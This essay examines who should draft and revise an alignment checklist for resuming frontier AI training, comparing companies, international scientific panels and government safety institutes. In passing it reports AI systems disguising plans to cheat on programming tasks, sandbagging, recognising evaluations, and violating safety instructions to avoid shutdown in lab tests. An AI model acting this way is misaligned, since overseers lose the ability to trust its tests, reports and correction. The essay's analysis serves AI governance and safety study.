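# Who should write and revise the alignment checklist for resuming frontier AI training

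## What a restart checklist is and what its author decides

A halt on frontier AI training is a binding or agreed stop to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Frontier systems are the most capable of their day, and at present they come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A temporary halt needs a rule for ending it. The rule could be a date, a vote or a restart checklist, which is a written list of results that researchers must show before training resumes. These results concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

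Each checklist item has three parts: a problem, the evidence that would show someone has solved it, and the standard that evidence must meet. "Models must not deceive their overseers" gives only the problem. To turn it into a checklist item, a drafter must add what counts as evidence (a test, a proof, an outside audit) and how much is enough (how many trials, on which models, with what failure rate). People who agree that models must not deceive their overseers can still disagree about the evidence and the standard, and the restart date depends on both.

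### Four jobs

The author writes the checklist and keeps it up to date. An adopter gives it force by passing a law, concluding a treaty or signing an agreement among companies. An assessor judges whether a particular system or result meets a particular item. Finally, somebody orders the restart. That decision is partly political. A government could keep a halt in place after developers had met every item, or lift it early because a rival country had broken it.

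One organisation can do all four jobs, and under the companies' voluntary safety policies one usually does. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman described the arrangement at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where Bowman led a safety research group. The company writes its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the tests and safeguards that must come before more capable models. Its researchers produce the evidence, another internal team challenges it, and the board signs off. Bowman thought the board would decide reasonably well but that outsiders would have little reason to trust it, and called for widely respected outside bodies to adjudicate instead. The essay does not call for outside bodies to write the policy.

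Public argument has also focused mostly on verification and enforcement. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits to AI capability, critics pointed out that they had not said who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came closer to addressing the author's job. It reviewed an earlier OpenAI framework and found that the company had worked out the parts about overriding other laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and the threshold definitions, which are the author's responsibility. An honest assessor can only apply the checklist as written, and has no grounds for stopping a system that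 meets a lax item.

### One item in three wordings

One likely item on any restart checklist is "we can monitor what the model is doing", because Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing a first limit to focus on monitorability, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The main method today is to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explained that this can work because developers reward the final result and don't reward or penalize the written reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But he also reported that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise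 many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

Here are three ways to draft the item. The numbers are only illustrative.

- As a research milestone: "Researchers have developed a way to monitor AI systems that does not depend on a model's written reasoning."
- As a test score: "On a standard set of tasks, monitors catch at least 99% of the model's attempts at sabotage and raise false alarms in at most 1% of honest runs."
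- As an expert judgement: "A panel of qualified experts with full access finds that the developer can tell what the model is doing well enough to prevent serious harm."

The milestone resembles what Pachocki asked for in November, when the example given was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported. As worded above, the whole field passes the milestone once one laboratory publishes a method, because every other laboratory can cite the same paper, even if it has never tried the method on its own models. A drafter who wants each developer to show that the method works on its own models has to write that requirement in. The word "developed" is also loose. A company could demonstrate a technique on a small model and a few behaviours, then announce that the milestone has been met. Some developers already use interpretability,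 the study of a model's internal workings, to supplement their alignment tests. Yet Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, found it unclear how far the new techniques improve on simple baselines. Researchers could therefore disagree in good faith today about whether the field has reached the milestone.

A test score leaves less room for that argument. Any developer able to run the tests can pass, large or small, and outsiders can repeat the measurement. A weak model may pass most easily, since its sabotage is likely to be clumsy. But a developer can train towards the score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, describes the same weakness in the automated scorers that companies use in training. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* treats these scorers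 as imperfect stand-ins for human judgement that models learn to exploit.

Training a model to improve its monitoring score can also make the monitor less effective. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model wrote out its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. A laboratory that did the same before a restart test would see fewer alarms, but its monitor would be worse at detecting such plans.

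A model can also make a test unreliable by recognising that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model remarked on being evaluated so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. A score of 99% on a test that the model recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

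Expert judgement handles this better because a panel can reject a result it distrusts, much as Apollo did. Bowman expected developers to end up relying on something similar. Bowman doubted that anyone could set detailed pass marks in advance for systems with near-human autonomy, and proposed a safety case instead. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe under stated circumstances, and reviewers judge it against high-level criteria. This process favours developers with the staff to build a long argument and a reputation that makes experts inclined to believe it, so a small company with an equally transparent model might fail.

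A developer can also influence the panel in cruder ways, by lobbying over who sits on it, limiting what its members see, or writing persuasively. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* cites studies at OpenAI in which people debated before human judges, and dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Adding judges may not help much. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated.

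Suppose a company applies to resume training with a model whose written reasoning is still mostly readable. It would probably pass the test score, because its monitors can read that reasoning. Under the milestone, however well its own monitors worked, it would have to wait until some laboratory, perhaps a rival, had developed a method that works without written reasoning. The panel might well split, with some members sharing Pachocki's worry that readable reasoning is disappearing. The model is the same in each case, so the author's choice of criterion settles the result before the assessor starts work.

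Drafters can combine the forms, for instance by requiring both a score and an expert finding that the model did not recognise the test. Bowman wanted a separate safety case for this kind of evaluation integrity. Some discretion will still remain. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman, who favour measurable thresholds, conceded that interpreting the criteria will take some judgement.

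Bowman also proposed checking a draft with the "LeCun Test", named after Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. In the test, another developer adopts the text as binding policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. The draft passes if that developer would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. The panel wording above does badly if the sceptic picks the panel. With the score, failure would be easier to see, but a sceptic would see little reason to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

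Bowman lists four ways for commitments to go wrong: they can be too lax, too strict, too vague, or so detailed so early that they commit the company to pointless work. Bowman was thinking of one company's policy, where excessive strictness loses that company money and credibility. An overly strict restart checklist would keep the whole field from resuming frontier training.

### Three lists that already exist

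Three published lists of alignment problems show what different kinds of author produce. None of them was meant as a condition for restarting anything.

Bowman's September 2024 essay, now a historical document, sets out what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to accomplish as its models improved. It divides the goals into two periods, one of preparation and one in which AI systems can do most of the research work. Bowman listed no goals for the period after that, when systems are broadly superhuman, reasoning that the decisive work would have to be complete by then. Bowman states explicitly that the essay does not commit Anthropic to anything and that most people there would dispute at least a few of its major points.

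Bowman's checklist includes several goals that have no section of their own in the other two lists, such as guarding research secrets, preparing the company's finances and morale for a pause, and laying the groundwork for the welfare of AI systems. The most revealing goal is staying close to the frontier, which Bowman called "perhaps our top priority" in the first period, subject to safety constraints. This goal makes sense for a company but not on a restart checklist. The author's position also affects the standards. Bowman did not want to settle for alignment methods that need too much expert monitoring to allow wide release, partly because the company had to remain viable as a business. A government drafting the same item might accept those methods.

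An international group of scientists wrote the Singapore Consensus. A planning committee of eight, from universities and institutes in North America, China and Singapore, drafted it and sent the draft to participants in an April 2025 conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and officials from several governments. After several rounds of comments, the text was meant to contain the points most participants agreed on.

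Song and colleagues cover topics that the other lists mostly omit. They include a section on metrology, the science of measurement, because existing tests of AI systems lack standardisation and precision. They ask how a system should behave when the people it serves want different things, and they call for field studies of how AI affects jobs, privacy and mental health. They leave out policy. They also record a disagreement that their method could not resolve. Some experts think a loss of human control over AI in the next several years is implausible, others think it is likely, and others see a modest but serious risk. Song and colleagues respond by recommending better ways to assess the risk. A group this broad can agree that a problem deserves research much more easily than it can agree on how good a solution has to be. The 2026 revision by Bengio and colleagues lists defining clear, workable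 red lines for loss of control as a research priority, but does not define them itself.

AISI launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, in July 2025, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Its backers include several governments as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The fund's research agenda, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, sets two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. It then groups the research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. An author of a restart checklist could copy the method used to draft this agenda. The institute's alignment team sketches a safety case for a promising approach,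 looks for holes, and tries to restate each one as a well-defined problem in an existing field, as UK AISI explained in a post on its research agenda.

Unlike the other lists, this one includes mathematical statements to prove or refute. Many concern debate, a proposal to train AI systems by having them argue in front of a weaker judge. In one recent version, a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns probabilities to them. The current proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI suspects this is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

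An answer to a question like that is very hard to fake, but it may be worth less than it appears because a theorem holds only under its assumptions. The debate theorems assume that every participant knows which steps of an argument are unstable, meaning that a small mistake in them can invalidate the whole argument. UK AISI concedes that this is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The agenda is also deliberately uneven. UK AISI favoured areas that it thinks the field underrates, and debate gets so much attention largely because the institute's staff and collaborators had been working on it.

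Set against the three parts of an item, an example from each list shows how much drafting would remain.

| List | Problem | Evidence required | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Checklist* | Align a system well beyond human ability | Left open | "Fully, perfectly solved", or an almost equally hard substitute |
| Singapore Consensus | Assess the risk of losing control of AI | Left open, with research directions | None |
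| Alignment Project | Does the estimator need exponential time? | A proof or a counterexample | Mathematical correctness |

The Alignment Project's question is the only complete item in the table and the least directly related to a decision about training. Nobody at AISI has suggested that answering it would make a restart safe.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No general halt is in force, although OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or delayed some of their own training this year. Several current proposals would still need a restart checklist. Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted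 that Pachocki did not specify where that limit should lie. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined legislation that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

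Two positions leave no use for a restart checklist. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. Sanders and Casar want to permanently outlaw superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, so there would be nothing to restart.

A third objection is that nobody may be able to write the list. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that approving models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, an honest author would have to include items that nobody yet knows how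 to meet, and the halt would last until somebody learned how.

### Four tests for an author

Any candidate for writing the checklist faces four tests. The first, acceptance, is whether the parties whose cooperation a halt depends on, chiefly governments and developers, would treat the list as binding when it goes against them. A technically excellent list fails if even one major country sees its author as serving a rival.

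Capture occurs when a group with a stake in the result uses money, staff, information or appointments to steer the checklist's author. The stake need not be commercial. A group that wanted the halt never to end could steer the author into including items that no system could meet.

The author decides what to do when informed experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence. It can drop the disputed item, weaken it until everyone will sign, put it to a vote, or publish it with the names and reasons of those who object. Each choice leaves the adopter with a different impression of how much the experts know.

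Revision covers how often the list changes, what prompts a change and who may propose one. An item that names chain-of-thought monitoring could be out of date within a year. But a list that changes every few months gives developers no fixed target and gives everyone with a stake in the outcome repeated chances to lobby.

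## The case for an international scientific panel

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A halt that left out either country would do little to stop frontier training, and neither government has much reason to trust a checklist drafted by the other. An international scientific panel would let scientists from many countries write a single checklist, which each government could adopt without deferring to its rival.

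People who run such panels say the purpose is to give governments a shared source of evidence. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN's new panel should provide "an authoritative reference point", and stressed that its first assessment was going to every government. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told China Daily that governments had many questions about AI and little agreement on the technical facts, so the report set out to give them shared evidence. Geopolitical rivalry need not prevent this. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where Western and Chinese scientists discussed limits on AI while their governments competed.

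A panel can also draw on more kinds of expertise than most governments have. The items on a restart checklist would involve machine learning, computer security, the science of measurement and probably several branches of mathematics. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. For those countries, an international panel may be the only way to influence the checklist.

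Supporters also value a panel's independence from any one government or company. A developer writing the checklist would want to resume training, and a government writing it would have its own industry and armed forces to consider. A panel can reduce the influence of such interests by limiting how many members come from one country or organization. No more than two of the UN panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and every member promises not to take instructions from any government.

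The international bodies are less independent of one another. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an informal series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Several other people are involved in more than one of these groups. Agreement among their texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four groups with no members in common.

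### Three ways to run a panel

Three existing bodies could serve as models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Governments' control over the text differs in each case.

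| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects | Governments nominate advisers to the chair | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints |
| Drafting | Lead authors for each chapter | A writing team of over 30 | The 40 members, with UN staff support |
| Review | Experts, then governments and experts together | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | Mainly the members so far |
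| Last word | Governments, line by line, on the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |

### The IPCC

Governments are involved in an IPCC report from the beginning. Under procedures that the IPCC (2013) has amended several times since 1999, participants in a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to go ahead and set the scope and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. An elected bureau picks the lead authors, mostly from these nominees, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience.

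The IPCC's lead authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft. Each chapter has its own review editors, who are not allowed to oversee material they wrote. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

*How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) explains that governments "accept" the full report, meaning that they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated each sentence. They "approve" its short "summary for policymakers" line by line, in consultation with the scientists who wrote the report. The scientists make sure that no change to the summary contradicts the underlying chapters, but they may also edit the chapters afterwards to keep them consistent with the approved summary.

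The IPCC regards governments' line-by-line endorsement as a source of its report's authority. This endorsement is the best argument for copying the procedure, because a government that has agreed to every line cannot easily dismiss the text later as the work of foreign scientists.

Approval sessions also give governments a chance to weaken the text. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, describes them as the last chance to shape the report in its most significant form, because sentences from the summary are reused in ministers' speeches and climate negotiations. In 2023, delegates from 195 nations spent a week on one summary. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. The session ended 49 hours late, which raised concerns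 about who could take part, although IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reported that no single delegation dominated.

That summary didn't require anyone to do anything. A restart checklist would decide when companies could train again, so delegates would have more reason to fight over it. They could bargain a required detection rate down from 99% to 95%, or add "where feasible" to a requirement for outside testing. A government with a laboratory close to meeting one version of an item would want to defend that wording. The scientists in the room could object to a false statement, but they couldn't object to a lower pass mark on the same grounds.

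### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned this report, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one representative to its Expert Advisory Panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

The nominees advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but do not write it. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took part in this round. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". More than 100 experts contributed in total.

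No government approves the wording. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only", although IISD reports that it also helps to shape the scope. Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for the report, and the writing team has full discretion over its content. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or the supporting governments.

A checklist written this way would probably be more coherent than one negotiated by 195 delegations. One editor could make sure the items fitted together and each had a usable standard, and no delegation could trade one item for another. But nobody outside the writing team would have committed to anything. A government that disliked an item could cite the disclaimer and call the item the opinion of Bengio and some colleagues.

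The way the report is administered might also cause trouble. Nine of the 14 people named in its secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Quebec. The British Crown owns the copyright. These arrangements matter little for a review of published evidence. But if the report determined when American and Chinese companies could resume training, both governments would want to know why staff of a British government institute were managing the drafts.

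### The UN panel

The UN panel has wider political backing than the International AI Safety Report, but it has a powerful opponent. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, geography and gender. The Assembly then appoints them for three years. Candidates must declare conflicts of interest, and the two co-chairs must come from one developed and one developing country. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

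The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025. Six months later it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, objected that the UN was going well beyond its authority and expertise. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans and two members from China.

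The panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. UN staff helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on substance. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but governments do not approve the text. The members settle it by broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

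The report, published in July 2026, includes findings directly relevant to a restart checklist. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they already sometimes fail to. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

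These findings take up a small part of a report that also covers science, health, education, agriculture, the economy, security, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets, the AI supply chain and the environment, but alignment was not on the list. The report's breadth reflects what governments want from the UN. Before the panel presented its findings at a UN meeting in Geneva, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank national capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. To give a restart checklist sustained attention, the panel would need a separate working group, which its terms already allow it to set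 up.

The bigger legal obstacle is that the panel may deal only with non-military matters. Its members read this limit strictly, leaving out even chemical and biological risks where they concern the military domain. A restart checklist with the same limit would not cover models trained for armed forces. Companies might then have to wait while a defence ministry kept training, or a government might reclassify a project as military to avoid the checklist.

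### Assessing evidence and prescribing action

A restart checklist is prescriptive, but all three bodies are supposed to avoid telling governments what to do. IPCC summaries must be "policy-neutral", the AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive".

The main objection to having a panel write the checklist is that the panel would lose the trust that made it useful. Governments accept scientific panels partly because the findings leave them free to act as they choose. Lovelace told the UN that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". This is an odd complaint about a panel that isn't allowed to prescribe anything, but it would be much fairer if the panel's list kept American companies from training.

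One reply is that the panel could identify which alignment problems remain unsolved and leave the adopter to decide which of them developers must solve before they restart. Scientists already do the first part. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 Singapore Consensus as "not a policy document", but it lists several open problems that would fit a restart checklist, including how to build tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and how people can verify oversight that developers have handed over to other AI systems. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, so staff from American and Chinese companies can evidently work on such a list together.

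Scientists could also say what evidence to collect. In its methodology reports, the IPCC gives governments guidelines for counting their greenhouse gas emissions but doesn't set limits on them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong suggests a similar role in AI for scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere, who would determine which capabilities need testing and what evidence developers should supply before deployment. Dong concedes that politics will still affect where the red lines go. On this model, the panel would write the first two parts of each checklist item, the problem and the evidence, and the adopter would write the standard.

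The division is hard to maintain because "unsolved" already implies a standard. The UN panel's finding that reliable methods of control are lacking depends on how reliable they would need to be. A monitor that catches 99% of sabotage attempts might be good enough for a model that answers customers' emails, but far from good enough for one that runs a laboratory's experiments. Anyone who calls the problem unsolved has some level of performance in mind, even if they never write it down. That unwritten level could determine whether a halt ends. If the panel announced that reliable methods now existed, the adopter would come under heavy pressure to lift the halt, even if it had formally kept that decision for itself.

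A panel that names only five open problems, rather than 40, has already made most of the adopter's choice. Readers may also assume that any problem missing from the list has been solved or was never serious.

The UN panel found that most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they cannot easily judge which unsolved problems are dangerous enough to justify a halt. Many would copy the panel's list into law. The United States and China are better able to choose for themselves, but if they did, the two countries with the most to gain from a restart would be setting the standards for everyone else.

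A ban on prescription also does not keep out all advice. The UN panel's preliminary report calls for "more sustained processes" of dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". The wording is mild, but most readers would take it as a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that hosts the panel.

It would be better for the adopter to first state how much risk it would accept, for example a chance of no more than one in a thousand per year that a given model seriously sabotages its overseers. The panel would then say what results would support the claim that a model is within that limit. Scientists can do this without deciding whether one in a thousand is the right figure, and everyone can see which part of the checklist item was a political choice.

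A panel can say what evidence would establish a given level of risk only if the science can connect test results to that level. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio, at a UN event in September 2026, distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate from the evidence, where experts still disagree. Many items on a restart checklist would depend on extrapolation because they would concern models that nobody has trained yet. If asked what evidence would establish a one-in-a-thousand risk, a panel might have to answer that no available test could establish it. The adopter would then have to decide for itself whether to accept weaker evidence or keep the halt in place.

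Governments could also explicitly authorize a panel to prescribe. The UN panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", and the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. A resolution requesting a checklist would settle the panel's authority within the UN, but it would also confirm the American objection, unless the United States had changed its position by then.

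### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on recommendations without a mandate from any government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the participants and what they signed. The participants include the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and people from Chinese AI companies and from a Chinese institute that helps set technical standards. Sam Bowman, who wrote *The Checklist* at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

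The Safe AI Forum has hosted the recent meetings with local partners. The participants work out a joint statement and then take it to officials. In Venice, policymakers and former heads of state joined only for the second half, after the scientists had developed their text. This order protects the wording from the kind of bargaining that happens at the IPCC, but it means no government has agreed to anything.

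The statements are much more direct than anything the official panels may publish. At the first meeting, Bengio urged developers to show that their approach was safe before training, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing, the participants called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

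The Venice statement comes closest to describing how a restart checklist might operate. As quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, it would require frontier developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. Countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards, and experts and safety authorities would regularly update a list of verified practices. In Shanghai, participants again called for safety assurance from developers and for red lines that outsiders can verify, and also called for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that the Shanghai statement had a more urgent tone. Earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future, while the Shanghai statement warned that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine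 their creators' attempts at control.

The texts' influence is less certain. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said many governments, including China's, had used them to form policies and regulations. Zhang helped convene the meetings, and the account of Chinese officials' enthusiasm in Beijing also comes from the organisers. Neither source identifies a rule that a government adopted because of a statement.

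The signatories also chose to come and sign. The roughly 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter in October 2026 were self-selected too. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun did not sign and attributes recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. The letter is good evidence that many scientists want an international body to write binding standards, but poor evidence of what a panel that included LeCun would agree on.

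Turning the statements into checklist items with evidence and standards would also test the agreement between governments, which may be using the same words to mean different things. Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, but DigiChina's *Forum* finds it unclear whether China's leaders mean the alignment risks that worry safety researchers. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. The Chinese and US governments could both endorse a statement about keeping AI under human control, then find that they disagree once a drafter attaches a test to it.

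## The case for government safety institutes

The job of government safety institutes is to take a phrase that everybody accepts and devise a test for it. These public bodies include UK AISI, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The best reason to let government safety institutes write a restart checklist is that they test models themselves, so they know how tests go wrong in ways that people who only read the published results don't. Models can score well by looking up answers online, disabling a check they were failing, or finding a solution file left in by mistake. A company hosting a model may serve a degraded version of it, so the tester measures a weaker system than the real one. These examples come from the International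 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that the institutes of nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026. An author who had met such problems would guard against them in the evidence part of each checklist item, for instance by requiring developers to keep full logs of every run. UK AISI's alignment team also has practice in the step before that, defining the problem.

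Government institutes can also keep test material secret. Some test questions have to stay private because a developer could train its model on them, and others because they contain details of biological weapons or working methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Canada's institute favours publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding such material, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A checklist could follow the same rule, with the institute publishing what each item measures and the score it requires but keeping the questions to itself. This secrecy would be hard to combine with the IPCC's practice of publishing its drafts and comments. A government can also give its own staff security clearance to examine military models, which the UN panel may not examine.

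Government safety institutes also have a stronger right to decide how strict the checklist should be. A lax checklist puts the public at risk, and an overly strict one deprives people of whatever the next models would have done for them. Institutes answer to governments, which voters can remove, whereas voters have no such power over Yoshua Bengio or the board of Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI was an issue in the midterm elections that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and that the party's leaders have called for AI legislation.

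However, an institute can only test the models it has access to. American developers share models with the government before release under a voluntary process that President Donald Trump created by executive order in June, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that disliked a draft item could stop sharing its models, and CAISI would then know less when writing the next draft. A law enforcing a halt would need to make access compulsory.

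### The international network

Other countries would see a checklist from one country's institute as that country's own. The institutes address this by working together. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's mission statement (2024) sets out plans for research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common testing practices, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and help for countries at every level of development to take part.

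In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. CAISI hosted them and people from industry in San Diego that month. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions from the meeting. The points of agreement include practices that few scientists in any field would object to, such as stating an evaluation's objective before starting, describing the methods well enough for others to repeat them, and reporting how uncertain the results are.

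The UK, as the network's coordinator for 2026, took on the job of turning these points into detailed guidance. The members completed the first document in time for a July meeting in Seoul.

### What ten institutes could agree on

The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. The members wrote it for outside evaluators rather than regulators, and most of it concerns tests of what models can do. It follows the order of an evaluator's work. The evaluator decides why to run a test, defines what it should measure, and checks that an existing set of questions measures that. The evaluator then designs the test, runs small trials, runs the full test, and looks for errors.

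The most precise advice is about elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. Making those adjustments on the same questions used for the final score makes the score misleading. The members therefore recommend three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% kept unseen until the final run. They treat the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

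Suppose a drafter relied on this guidance to write the item requiring monitors to catch at least 99% of a model's attempts at sabotage.

| What the drafter must settle | What the guidance offers |
|---|---|
| What counts as sabotage? | Write a precise definition in advance and state what it excludes |
| Who grades the runs? | Software or a model, checked against human judgements on a representative sample |
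| How many attempts? | Calculate the number needed, within the budget |
| What if the model recognises the test? | Report any written signs of it and discuss the effect on the result |
| Is 99% enough? | Nothing, because interpreting results is out of scope |

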